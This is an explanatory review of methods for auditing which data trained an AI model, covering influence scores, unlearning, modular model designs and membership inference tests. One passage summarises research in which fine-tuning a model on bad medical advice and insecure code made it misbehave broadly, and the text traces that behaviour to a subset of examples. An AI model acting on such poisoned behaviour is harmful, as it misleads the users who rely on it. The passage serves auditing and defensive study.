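The most informative recent test is CATT, which Yu and colleagues published in October 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with about 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, so that only the fine-tuning documents could have taught the model the answers. One task used made-up functions that always return the same value. The other used rules for sorting objects into two queues, such as sending luggage with a red strap to the Birch queue.

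The researchers then changed one property of the dataset at a time. They varied the number of differently worded documents about each fact from 1 to 50. For the function task they also added distractors, which copied the wording of the test questions but described other functions. For each question they measured each method's *recall*. If N documents taught the fact, recall was the share of those documents that the method ranked in its top N. With 50 facts, a random ranking would score about 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

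On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with fifty, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero and hurt EK-FAC. On the queue rules, no gradient-based method scored above 0.32.

BM25, a keyword search method, did well throughout because the function names and object properties were distinctive words that appeared in both the questions and the right documents. An auditor looking for the source of a named fact should therefore try a keyword search first. BM25 took about six seconds on an ordinary processor, while a job that computed EK-FAC and two simpler scores for 5,000 documents took about 39 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

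Redundancy may not explain all of the decline. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps at about 1,000, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were fifty. Part of the decline could come from each document having less effect on the model. A low score for one of fifty equivalent documents may also not be a mistake, since removing that document alone would probably change little. But the score still misleads an auditor, who wants to know about all fifty.

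The benchmark also revealed a fixable fault. If the model gives a token probability p, the standard loss for that token is −log p. The gradient of this loss contains the factor 1 − p, so a token predicted with 99% confidence contributes only a hundredth of what it would without that factor. After training, the words that state a fact are often those the model predicts most confidently. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes their contribution further with tokens unrelated to the question.

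Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with −log[p/(1 − p)], whose gradient lacks the factor, and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens. In one function experiment with distractors, they tested the simplest method, which just compares gradients:

| Loss | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Changed | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across six methods and all the tasks, the two changes together raised average recall by 35–72 percentage points.

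The researchers also tested this on an existing collection of real-world facts to see whether it worked outside their own benchmark. They removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method found more important documents. When they removed the most documents, the new loss increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK's choices, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC's choices. Counting only the top tokens mattered much less here, so most of the improvement probably came from the new loss.

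All the test questions had one-token answers, and an auditor of a real model has no known answers to help choose how many tokens to count. The fine-tuning also damaged the models, three of which scored 16–30 points below the original on a general knowledge test. A loss that large would be unusual in a commercial product.

### What the top-ranked documents contain

CATT adds facts to a finished model, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues studied facts and grammar that a model learns in its main training. They used GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each fact, they removed the sentences that mentioned both things it connects, such as Paris and France, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a second model on the remaining data. They kept only the facts that the model trained on all the data knew and the second model did not, then tested whether influence scores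 pointed to the removed sentences that mentioned both things.

For facts, at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences did so in one collection of texts, and at most 26% in Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of one method's top ten mentioned only one of the two things. Such sentences may have helped, since a model that has read a lot about Paris may be more likely to name it. But some scored high because the researchers rescaled every gradient to the same length, which gave too much weight to very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

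Results for grammar were better but uneven. The best method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for words such as "himself", where BM25 scored 100%. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs. They warn that mistaken scores could lead to "unwarranted blame", a serious risk if a regulator uses the scores to decide whose data a company misused.

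Other experiments show that removing high-scoring documents may do less than the scores suggest. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attempt to make a small language model less toxic by removing the documents that most influenced toxic output. Removing the top 10% cut toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half of all documents cut it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Targeting individual tokens instead cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that a few tokens account for most of the effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the results of removing or reweighting data.

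The results are better in some cases of poisoning. In *Concept Influence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful material such as bad medical advice and insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They ranked the training examples by influence on this behaviour. Training on just the top 10–20% could produce a model that behaved worse than one trained on the full set. An auditor with a suspect fine-tuning set could run the same check, since fine-tuning a model of this size is affordable.

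A company could try several methods and report only the one whose results clear its data. A claimant seeking compensation could do the same. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns about such selection. An auditor can guard against it by recording the method, the behaviour and the settings before seeing any scores, and by reporting every method she tried.

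### A commercial product

Seekr sells training-data attribution as part of its platform for building models and recommends it for debugging, auditing and compliance. A customer submits a question and, optionally, the model's answer. The software returns question-and-answer pairs from the fine-tuning data, each labelled with its influence (high, medium or low) and a file identifier for its source document.

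Seekr's *Training data attribution* limits its attribution tool to models that customers fine-tuned with Seekr's own software after 22 September 2025, and excludes models tuned with human preferences or reinforcement learning. The tool never covers the data used to train the original model. If a customer fine-tunes a model twice, the results for the second version cover only the second dataset. The customer could therefore fine-tune on barred data, fine-tune again on lawful data, and get a report that lists only lawful examples.

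The model must also be running on Seekr's platform, so an auditor should make her queries before the company shuts the model down. An empty result means little because, according to the documentation, the software may have found no relevant training pairs, and it removes pairs it considers irrelevant.

According to Seekr's product page, "an internal evaluator LLM" rates each training pair as high, medium, low or irrelevant. For documents that a system retrieves at run time, Seekr tests influence by removing a source and generating the answer again. It describes no such test for training pairs, because removing one would require retraining the model. A "high" label may therefore reflect how relevant a pair looks to the evaluator more than how much the answer depends on it.

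Seekr's documentation and product page give no error rates for these labels, so an auditor would have to measure them herself before using the labels as evidence. She could fine-tune a model on the platform with invented facts, as in CATT, and count how often the tool labels the right pairs as highly influential.

### Attribution without the model's weights

Outsiders rarely have the model weights that these methods need. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an outsider with the training data could train a stand-in model and compute scores from it instead. They used TRAK and measured how well the stand-in's scores predicted the behaviour of 50 retrained copies of the real model.

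| Real model | Stand-in | Size compared with real model | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | Same design | 1 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9 | Logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 (text) | Same design | 1 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Matching the real model's design mattered more than matching its size. As a stand-in, TinyResNet, with 1.5% of the real model's parameters, did twice as well as the much larger ResNet-18. Training the stand-in to imitate the real model's outputs made little difference, so access to those outputs doesn't make up for not knowing the design. An auditor who knows only that a product uses a neural network has little basis for choosing a stand-in.

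Even the best text score, 0.17, is low. An auditor might use rankings of this quality to choose which datasets to examine first, but a finding about any one document would be little better than a guess.

### Scores for data the model never saw

Influence scores cannot prove that a developer used a document, because the formula gives a score to any document, including one that was never in the training set. For example, the list 2, 4, 6, 8, 20 has a mean of 8 and contains no 30, but the formula still predicts that removing a 30 would shift the mean by (8 − 30)/5 = −4.4. The large score shows only that including a 30 would have changed the mean substantially.

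Zhang and colleagues found the same thing in a real language model. They computed scores for a set of Wikipedia text using both GPT-2 fine-tuned on that text and the original GPT-2. The original model's scores had an LDS of 0.182, slightly better than the fine-tuned model's 0.161. TRAK scores carried some information even when computed from image classifiers with random parameters. This is convenient for a developer choosing training data, but it means an auditor could get a plausible ranking of a publisher's articles from a model that never trained on them.

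A low influence score does not rule out that the model used a document. The document may have had many near-copies, its effect may have been limited to a few tokens and averaged out, or it may have influenced a behaviour the auditor didn't measure.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the person computing the scores already has the training data, and they refer anyone who lacks it to membership inference. So an auditor should first confirm, from the training records or another test, that the model was trained on the suspect datasets. She can then use influence scores to rank those datasets by their likely effect on a particular behaviour, and put her retraining budget towards training the model without any of the highest-ranked one.

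## Finding the model components that carry the data's effect

If an auditor could find the part of a network that carries a barred dataset's effect, the developer might be able to delete that part and keep the rest. This rarely works in an ordinary model because training mixes the effects of different datasets, but some researchers have built models that keep those effects separate.

### Why training spreads the effect

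Each training step starts from the parameters that the earlier steps produced, so a barred example changes every later update, including those from lawful examples. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, list this among the main reasons it is hard to remove data from a trained model.

A model with one parameter can show the problem. Suppose θ starts at 0 and each training step moves it halfway towards the current example. A barred example of 20 moves θ to 10, and a lawful example of 4 then moves it to 7. Without the barred example, the lawful one would have moved θ from 0 to 2. Even with a complete log, an engineer can't recover that 2 by subtracting the barred example's step of 10 from the final value, which gives −3. The subtraction fails because the barred example also changed the lawful step from +2 to −3.

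In a large network this happens to billions of parameters at once. The model also reuses what it has learned, so it reproduces a memorised article with the same grammar and vocabulary it uses for everything else. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) concludes that removing memorised text from a finished model without damaging its general abilities is impractical.

### What a feature's top examples show

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers who study the inside of a network often use a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small second network that they train on the outputs of one layer of a finished model. It learns a long list of vectors, called *features*, and rewrites each layer output h as a sum of a few of them:

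h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, with nearly all the a's equal to zero.

Here each d is a feature and each a is how active that feature is. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 16,384 features, about 32 of which were active for any one token.

To work out what a feature means, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and read the passages that activate the feature most. Neuronpedia, a public website, displays such passages for features from several open models. If a feature's top passages all mention medical scans, a reader can reasonably call it a medical-scan feature.

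The passages may come from outside the training data, as in a nearest-neighbour search. For example, Neuronpedia hosts features for Google's Gemma models, whose training data Google has not published. The passages show what the feature responds to but not which data created it, so an auditor who finds a barred report among them learns only that the model recognises the subject.

### Tracing a component back to its training data

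In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) adapt the influence formula to find the data that created a component. They replace the model's loss on a test sentence with a score for how well the component does its job, and they count only the parameters inside it.

Most of their experiments concern *induction heads*, components that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head makes B more likely. Chen and colleagues studied these heads in four small Pythia language models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They scored all the training sequences from the stretch of training in which the heads form, then repeated that stretch with one of two changes:

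- **Deletion.** They blocked the updates from the highest-scoring sequences, at most 10% of the total. The heads formed later or more weakly.
- **Repetition.** They inserted extra copies of the highest-scoring sequences. The heads formed sooner.

Deleting or repeating the same number of random sequences had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the scores identified data that mattered to the component. Few attribution studies include such a check.

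The influential sequences had no common subject. Many were XML, LaTeX, database rows or meaningless repeated characters. Chen and colleagues had another language model write programs that generate similar patterns, and adding this synthetic text raised the head scores by about 10–16%. Patterns found with the smallest model worked better on the largest model than patterns found with the largest model itself.

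Still, the models eventually reached similar head scores with or without the changes. The heads kept developing even when the researchers blocked 95% of the sequences in one short window. A barred archive full of XML might therefore rank first for this component even though the model would probably have acquired the component without it. The archive would have affected when the model learned the skill, but the finished model would depend on the archive little or not at all.

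An audit would more often concern a feature for a particular subject, and the evidence for such features is limited. Chen and colleagues give examples of high-scoring text for sparse-autoencoder features and for larger models (1 billion and 7 billion parameters), but they did not retrain any models in these cases. Their scores also leave out indirect effects, such as when data changes an earlier component that the studied one relies on.

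### Whether memorised examples have a location

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* that memorisation of particular examples often depends on a small set of neurons scattered across many layers, and is not confined to the last layer or to any few layers. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) identifies one influential "memorization head" in a language model that could recite 100-token paragraphs, but its experiments often could not make the model forget those paragraphs without changing others.

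Finding where a model stores a fact may not show where to change it either. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact with a method called *causal tracing*:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle", here 0.923.
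2. Add random noise to the words "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but copy in the original outputs of a few neighbouring layers.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns. If it rises to 0.47, those layers have restored about half.

Hase and colleagues then edited one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, and found that edits did not work better where tracing had located the fact. At the layer that engineers usually edit, the correlation between the tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Some layers were easier to edit than others, wherever the fact seemed to be. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

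Later work has qualified this result without overturning it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) reports that the method of localisation matters. Edits to the components where the model looks up a fact lasted better than edits to the components that format the fact as an answer. After the second kind of edit, the model could still give the fact when the question was reworded. But *LACUNA* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that success at unlearning also has no causal link to targeting the parameters that localisation methods identify.

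*LACUNA* also points out that much of this research is circular. If researchers use one attribution method to decide where a fact is stored and then test another method against that answer, they measure only whether the two methods agree. The *LACUNA* testbed avoids this by fixing which parameters will store the information before the model is trained on it.

How much the unwanted knowledge overlaps with the model's other knowledge probably matters as much as where it is stored. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the model, using the same data and the same three removal algorithms. With all three, models in which different kinds of knowledge were more separate lost less of what they were meant to retain.

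### Sharded training

A developer can avoid having to search for the components that carry the data's effect by deciding before training which part of the system will learn from which data. Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA, splits the training set into *shards* and trains a separate sub-model on each. The system then combines the sub-models' answers, for example by averaging them. Each sub-model trains on its shard in slices, and the developer saves a checkpoint before adding each slice, so that retraining can restart from the last checkpoint saved before the barred data was added.

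Suppose four sub-models give a pair of photographs match scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.70. If only the third sub-model was trained on the tainted data, dropping it lowers the average to (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3 = 0.633. If the system accepts pairs that score at least 0.65, it now rejects this pair instead of accepting it.

That calculation also discards any lawful data in the third shard. If the developer retrains the third sub-model on its remaining data and it gives 0.7, the average is 0.65 and the system still accepts the pair. The auditor should check what else the shard contained before treating 0.70 − 0.633 as the tainted data's effect. If the first shard contained a copy of the tainted data, the auditor would have to remove both the first and third sub-models, leaving an average of 0.55.

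Bourtoule and colleagues measured the costs with 20 shards of 50 slices each:

| Task | Removal requests | Speed compared with full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times as fast | Under 2 points |
| House numbers | 18 | 2.45 times as fast | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet photographs | 39 | 1.36 times as fast | 19.45 points |

The speed-up shrinks because requests land in different shards. Eighteen requests spread at random over 20 shards would affect about 12 of them. The loss on ImageNet is large because each sub-model is trained on too little data for a hard task. Starting from an already trained model reduced the loss to about 2 points, but any tainted data used to train that starting model then affects every sub-model.

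### Language models with removable parts

*FlexOlmo*, from Ai2 (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), applies a similar idea to language models. The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public text. For each of seven further datasets, including news, computer code and Reddit posts, they trained a separate module, called an *expert*, alongside a frozen copy of the public model. A small component called a router selects which experts process each token. To withdraw a dataset, the developer deletes its expert and the matching row of the router.

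When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 across 24 benchmarks. A conventional model of the same type scored 46.3 with the same computing budget, and 51.5 when it trained on all the data with about twice the computation. Running a version of FlexOlmo with three active experts took 2.5 times as much computation per token as running an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model.

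The guarantee covers only what the expert learned. If the public text contains copies of the barred news articles, deleting the news expert does not remove their effect, and tainted public text affects every expert. The auditor may also want to ask whether the developer took the optional last step of improving the router by tuning it on public documents chosen for their resemblance to each private dataset. If so, the rest of the router may still be slightly affected by that choice after an expert is deleted.

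FlexOlmo has a separate part for each dataset, which would be impractical for millions of documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a finer-grained design called NULLs, used in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, 500 shared neurons are active for every article, and each article also activates its own fixed set of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. On average, two articles share only about one neuron from the pool.

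Training sorts facts into neurons without anyone labelling them. The shared neurons are updated on every article, and these updates tend to disturb a fact that appears in only one. The neurons assigned to that article face far less interference and learn the fact sooner, after which training does little to store it in the shared neurons. The developer can then remove an article by turning off the neurons assigned to it.

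The design did not measurably reduce general ability, with an average of 0.560 on four benchmarks compared with 0.555 for a standard model. The main limitation for audits is that the developer must define the sources before training. If the neurons correspond to articles and a court later bars everything by one contributor, whose sentences are scattered over thousands of articles, the developer cannot turn off only that contributor's text. Ghosal and colleagues also leave open how to fine-tune such a model without mixing the sources again.

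### Prototype models

Ley and colleagues' design, PRISM, organises a model by pattern instead of by source. Its last stage contains thousands of *prototypes*, vectors that training pulls towards groups of similar passages. For each new token, the model picks the prototypes closest to its current state and adds up their contributions:

score for each possible token = remainder + sum over active prototypes of (activation × that prototype's fixed score for the token).

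One prototype, for example, completes place names that begin with "San", favouring "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio". These prototypes are part of how the model makes its prediction, whereas a sparse autoencoder can only describe a finished model.

Across model sizes up to 1.6 billion parameters, PRISM's average benchmark score ranged from slightly better than a matched standard model's to about 2.4 points worse. The largest version trained at 97.3% of the standard speed. In return, tracing an output to training passages is much faster, because the software can store which prototypes each passage used. On a model with 124 million parameters, tracing was 470 times as fast as with EK-FAC, one of the standard influence methods.

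The method's speed does not show that its rankings are accurate. Ley and colleagues checked them against those of EK-FAC, which they do not regard as ground truth, and leave comparison with retrained models to future work. A barred news report and a licensed one on the same event would also share many prototypes, so switching those off would affect both.

Switching prototypes off can change what a model writes. Ley and colleagues suppressed 86 of the 16,384 prototypes, which they had linked to sexual content. Across 50,000 pairs of texts, the average rating for such content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, with almost no change in writing quality. But the layers before the prototypes also learned from the sexual material, and the suppression left those layers unchanged.

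### Which methods give certainty

Deleting a FlexOlmo expert comes with a guarantee that suppressing a prototype lacks, even though the two may look equally effective from outside. In *AI model disgorgement* (2024), Achille, Kearns and their Amazon colleagues sort the available methods by this difference. They call a guarantee deterministic if the data has not affected the resulting model at all, and probabilistic if its remaining effect is statistically negligible.

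| Method | When the developer must act | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the data | After discovering the problem | Deterministic |
| Unlearning (adjusting the finished model's weights) | After discovering the problem | Probabilistic |
| Compartmentalisation (separate sub-models) | Before training | Deterministic |
| Differential privacy (adding noise during training) | Before training | Probabilistic |
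| Dataset emulation (training on a synthetic substitute) | Before training | Deterministic |

Retraining gives certainty only about the files the developer leaves out. It can also disrupt products built around the old model, because the new model may answer differently.

Unlearning often starts from an estimate of the data's influence on the model. The developer shifts the weights to cancel that estimated influence and may add noise to hide whatever the estimate missed. The developer can calculate a limit on how much influence remains in a simple model, but has to measure it in a large neural network.

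**Compartmentalisation** gives certainty, but the amount of retraining needed depends on how the data was divided. A company that expects to lose a licence can put all of the licensor's data in one shard and later drop it with almost no work, although a sub-model trained on such uniform data may be poor. If the tainted data reached every shard, the company has to retrain everything. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023), an earlier version by Achille, Kearns and colleagues, describes an extreme design called ARCANE, which classifies items by comparing them with stored averages. The developer can remove an example by subtracting it from the average, which requires no retraining but loses some accuracy.

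**Differential privacy** limits how much any one record can affect the model, by an amount that depends on a number, ε, chosen by the developer. If an outsider's test for whether the model used a record gives a false alarm 5% of the time, it can detect real use at most about e^ε × 5% of the time. With ε = 0.1, that is 5.5%, barely better than guessing. The exponent grows with the number of records being tested for. For 30 records it is 3, and e³ × 5% is about 100%, so the limit rules nothing out. A setting that protects one OkCupid user may therefore give no guarantee for a set of three million photographs.

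**Dataset emulation** replaces the original data with synthetic data designed to differ from it. Whether it belongs among the deterministic methods is debatable, because the synthetic files exist only because of the originals, and an order worded like Everalbum's could well cover them. It also works badly so far. A flower classifier trained on an emulated dataset reached 52% accuracy, while one trained on the real photographs reached 96%.

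### Checking removal against a retrained model

Bourtoule and colleagues set a strict standard for removal, under which training on the data and then removing it should produce each possible model with the same probability as never training on it. Training is partly random, so comparing two sets of weights cannot establish this. Researchers instead compare the repaired model's behaviour with that of a model retrained without the data.

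The reference model, which was trained without the removed data, often still gets the answer right on that data. Achille and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has forgotten one photograph of a dog. It should still label the animal a dog, because a model trained without the photograph would. A repaired model that does unusually badly on the removed data therefore also fails the test, and its errors may reveal to an attacker what the developer removed.

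In one of the more thorough recent comparisons, Ghosal and colleagues compared the probability the Wikipedia model gave to the right answer to a fill-in question with the probability it gave to plausible wrong ones. The model could still predict some facts that appeared in only one article after that article was removed from it, but the retrained model could predict them too, presumably from related articles. An auditor without the retrained model for comparison might have counted these facts as failed removals.

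They also tested two common unlearning methods, which fine-tune a finished model to make the unwanted text less likely. Both damaged facts in related articles about as fast as they removed the target article's facts.

A further experiment used the seven Harry Potter books. Ghosal and colleagues trained one NULLs model on web text and the books, and a reference model on the web text alone. With the books' neurons switched off, the NULLs model matched the reference in four checks:

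- its loss on text from the books
- its answers to questions about them
- its resistance to prompts that software had optimised to extract the text
- the speed at which it relearned the books from a sample

A method called NPO had apparently removed the books from a standard model, but in the relearning check, fewer than ten steps of fine-tuning on part of the text reversed the unlearning on passages held back for testing. The retrained reference learned far more slowly, so the standard model must have kept much of what it had learned from the books.

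Other work also reports problems with unlearning. Ghosal and colleagues cite an experiment in which storing a model's weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, brought back information that unlearning had seemed to remove. Matlin and colleagues cite studies in which suppressed knowledge returned after training on independent facts, and another in which unlearning left gaps in related knowledge.

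When retraining a reference model is too expensive, an auditor with access to the weights can run a rougher relearning check. She fine-tunes a copy of the repaired model on half of the barred documents and tracks its loss on the other half, then does the same with similar documents written after the model's training ended. If the loss falls much faster for the barred documents, the model probably retains some of what it learned from them. Similar loss curves are weaker evidence that the documents' effect was removed, because the two sets may differ in difficulty and noise could hide a small remaining effect.

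## Testing whether a single document was used

*Membership inference* is a statistical test of whether one record or document was in a model's training data. It doesn't require access to that data, so it suits an auditor who can query the model but can't make the developer share the training data. However, the test usually makes too many mistakes to support an accusation about a document that a language model was trained on only once.

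### How the test works

An auditor looks in four steps for the rise in log-probability that training on a document tends to cause:

1. **Score the document.** She runs the text through the model and averages the log-probabilities of its tokens.
2. **Correct for predictability.** Some texts are easy for any model, such as a standard software licence. The *zlib ratio* divides the document's total log-probability by its size after file compression, because repetitive text compresses well. *Min-K%* averages only the least probable tokens, often the lowest 20%, because an unfamiliar text usually contains a few very surprising words.
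3. **Compare with a reference model.** If she has a reference model, she subtracts its score for the document.
4. **Set a threshold.** She scores documents that the developer cannot have used and picks a cut-off that few of them exceed.

Suppose a model assigns a software licence an average log-probability of −1.20 per token and a barred medical report −3.00. On raw scores, the licence looks more like training data. But if a reference model assigns them −1.21 and −3.10, the first model's scores are higher by 0.01 for the licence and 0.10 for the medical report, so the report now looks more like training data.

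Two numbers describe the errors at any threshold. The *true-positive rate* is the share of used documents the test flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of unused documents it flags. If 150 of 1,000 used documents and 10 of 1,000 unused documents exceed the threshold, the true-positive rate is 15% and the false-positive rate is 1%.

The *AUC* (area under the curve) summarises a test's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen used document scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A test can have a good AUC and still be useless for accusations, because those depend only on the very highest scores.

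### Benchmarks that split documents by date

To measure these error rates, researchers need to know which documents were used in training and which were not. Many benchmarks infer this from the documents' dates. WikiMIA, for example, treats Wikipedia text from before 2017 as used and text from after 2023 as unused. The two groups differ in topics, names and style, so a test can do well on the benchmark without detecting any effect of training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which simple classifiers beat the best published tests on several such benchmarks without using the model.

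Differences in file format can mislead in the same way. In one part of their study, Banaei and colleagues compared papers inserted into the training data, which were in LaTeX, a typesetting format, with unused papers converted from PDF. A model that had not trained on the inserted papers still separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer benchmark from the published training data of Ai2's OLMo 2 models. They matched used and unused documents on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. They also dropped any supposedly unused document that shared too much text with the training data. A classifier given only the words in each document could no longer tell the two groups apart.

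The best of the 18 tests had an average AUC of just 0.68. The zlib ratio, one of the oldest and simplest methods, matched the best of the newer ones. The 0.68 average overstates how well the tests work on ordinary text, because purpose-built collections of maths problems were much easier to detect. The eight most effective tests averaged 0.86 on these collections and 0.59 on everything else.

Shi and colleagues then replaced the matched used documents with randomly chosen ones. This changed some AUCs by as much as 0.42, in no consistent direction. On web pages about mathematics, the plain score's AUC rose by 0.29, while the zlib ratio's fell by 0.31. An auditor therefore can't correct a figure from a mismatched benchmark by lowering it slightly, because the true figure could be higher.

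### The OLMo 2 twin experiment

Banaei and colleagues, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, published the most informative test so far in October 2026. They controlled the training itself. OLMo 2 1B, a language model with a billion parameters, trains on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a second stage. Besides the data, Ai2 publishes the model as it was before the second stage and the random seed that fixes the order of the data. The researchers could therefore repeat the official stage with only the changes they wanted:

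1. They collected documents, mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. For the documents meant to be new to the model, they searched more than eight terabytes of training data and removed any that shared a run of 40 or more words with it.
2. They formed 7,814 pairs. The two documents in a pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally predictable to the model before the second stage.
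3. For each pair, a coin flip decided which document went into the training data and which stayed out.
4. They re-ran the whole 50-billion-token stage, replacing about 0.2% of the official chunks of text with the chosen documents.
5. They compared the result with the model that Ai2 had released from the same seed, which had trained on identical data everywhere else.

Ai2's released model therefore serves as the version trained without the data, a comparison model that auditors usually lack. The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair inserted once.

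A single exposure raised the average log-probability per token by 0.0221 more for the used document than for its partner, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The used document gained more in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect is almost certainly real. But the standard deviation across pairs was 0.0309, larger than the effect, so many unused documents scored higher than many used ones.

The table shows the percentage of documents used in training that the test caught with each reference model, at a 1% false-positive rate.

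| Reference model | AUC | Plain score | Standardised score | Plain, threshold per domain | Standardised, threshold per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2's run from the same seed | 0.767 | 3.8% | 8.8% | 16.5% | 31.4% |
| Ai2's run from another seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 8.1% | 8.2% | 20.2% |
| The model before the second stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| None (best of seven methods) | 0.566 | 1.6% | n/a | n/a | n/a |

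The standardised score divides a document's difference from the reference model by its estimated standard error, so a small, steady rise over thousands of tokens counts for more than a larger but erratic rise in a short post.

Without a reference model, the AUCs ranged from 0.517 to 0.566. These methods mostly measure how predictable a document is, and the pairing had removed differences in predictability. Shi and colleagues reported a higher AUC of 0.68, probably because they used maths collections and did not match documents on difficulty.

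Separate thresholds for each source help because most of the inserted text came from arXiv papers, and training on it had the side effect of making the model better at predicting arXiv papers in general. Unused arXiv papers gained 0.0421 per token, while the used ones gained only 0.0232 more than their partners. A single threshold has to be high enough to exclude those unused papers, so it misses most used documents from other sources. With separate thresholds, the test caught 52.0% of used Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers.

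Training a model on some documents can also make similar documents more predictable to it, and an auditor could easily mistake this side effect for evidence that the developer used those similar documents. For example, if a developer trained a model on licensed news, barred news articles would also become more predictable. Comparing them with unused recipes or forum posts would then make it look as if the developer had trained on the barred articles. The auditor has to compare them with similar news articles that the developer did not use.

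Nobody outside an experiment has an exact twin of the audited model. Ai2's run from another seed did nearly as well, but it trained on the same data mixture, which an outsider can reproduce only if the developer publishes it. For a commercial model with secret training data, an auditor's results would probably be closer to those in the bottom half of the table.

### Repeated copies and later training

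Some documents appear many times in a training set, and these are much easier to detect. For arXiv papers, Banaei and colleagues found that the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies:

| Copies in the training data | Extra log-probability per token | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

Each of the repeated conditions had only about 100 pairs, so one or two unused papers determined each threshold and the percentages are rough.

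Much of a single copy's effect on the model also faded during training. The researchers scored checkpoints saved every 1,000 updates and found that documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. Documents inserted late kept more of their effect but had lower peaks, because updates get smaller as the stage goes on. These differences nearly cancelled out, so early and late documents were about equally detectable in the finished model. The fading gives auditors another reason to ask for saved checkpoints.

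Developers usually turn a finished language model into an assistant by training it further on sample answers, human preferences and tasks with checkable results. Banaei and colleagues put both twins through Ai2's official version of this process. This training left 89% of the average effect in place, although the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. So a company can't assume that turning a model into an assistant removes the evidence.

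For long arXiv papers, scoring the first 4,096 tokens gave an AUC of 0.726, and scoring the rest added almost nothing. The document's format mattered more. When the model had trained on a paper's LaTeX text, the effect measured on the PDF version was only about a third as large, so an auditor should test the version that the developer is most likely to have had.

### Why thirteen pairs are enough

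The same weak signal becomes strong when an auditor combines several documents, because much of the variation between them averages out. *Power* is the chance that a test detects a real effect. For 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the usual approximation is

number of pairs ≈ [(1.645 + 0.842) × standard deviation / average effect]².

The two constants come from the normal distribution, one for the 5% level and one for the 80% power. With a standard deviation of 0.0309 and an effect of 0.0221, the formula gives 12.1, which rounds up to 13 pairs. Banaei and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing 13 pairs from their data, and the test detected the effect in 81% of draws. The test needed 14 pairs when the reference was the run from another seed, and 87 when it was the model from before the second stage.

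These figures depend on pairing every document with a well-matched unused one. When the researchers compared 13 arXiv papers that neither model had trained on with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test falsely indicated that the papers had been used in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more documents would not help, since the difference between the two sources doesn't average out.

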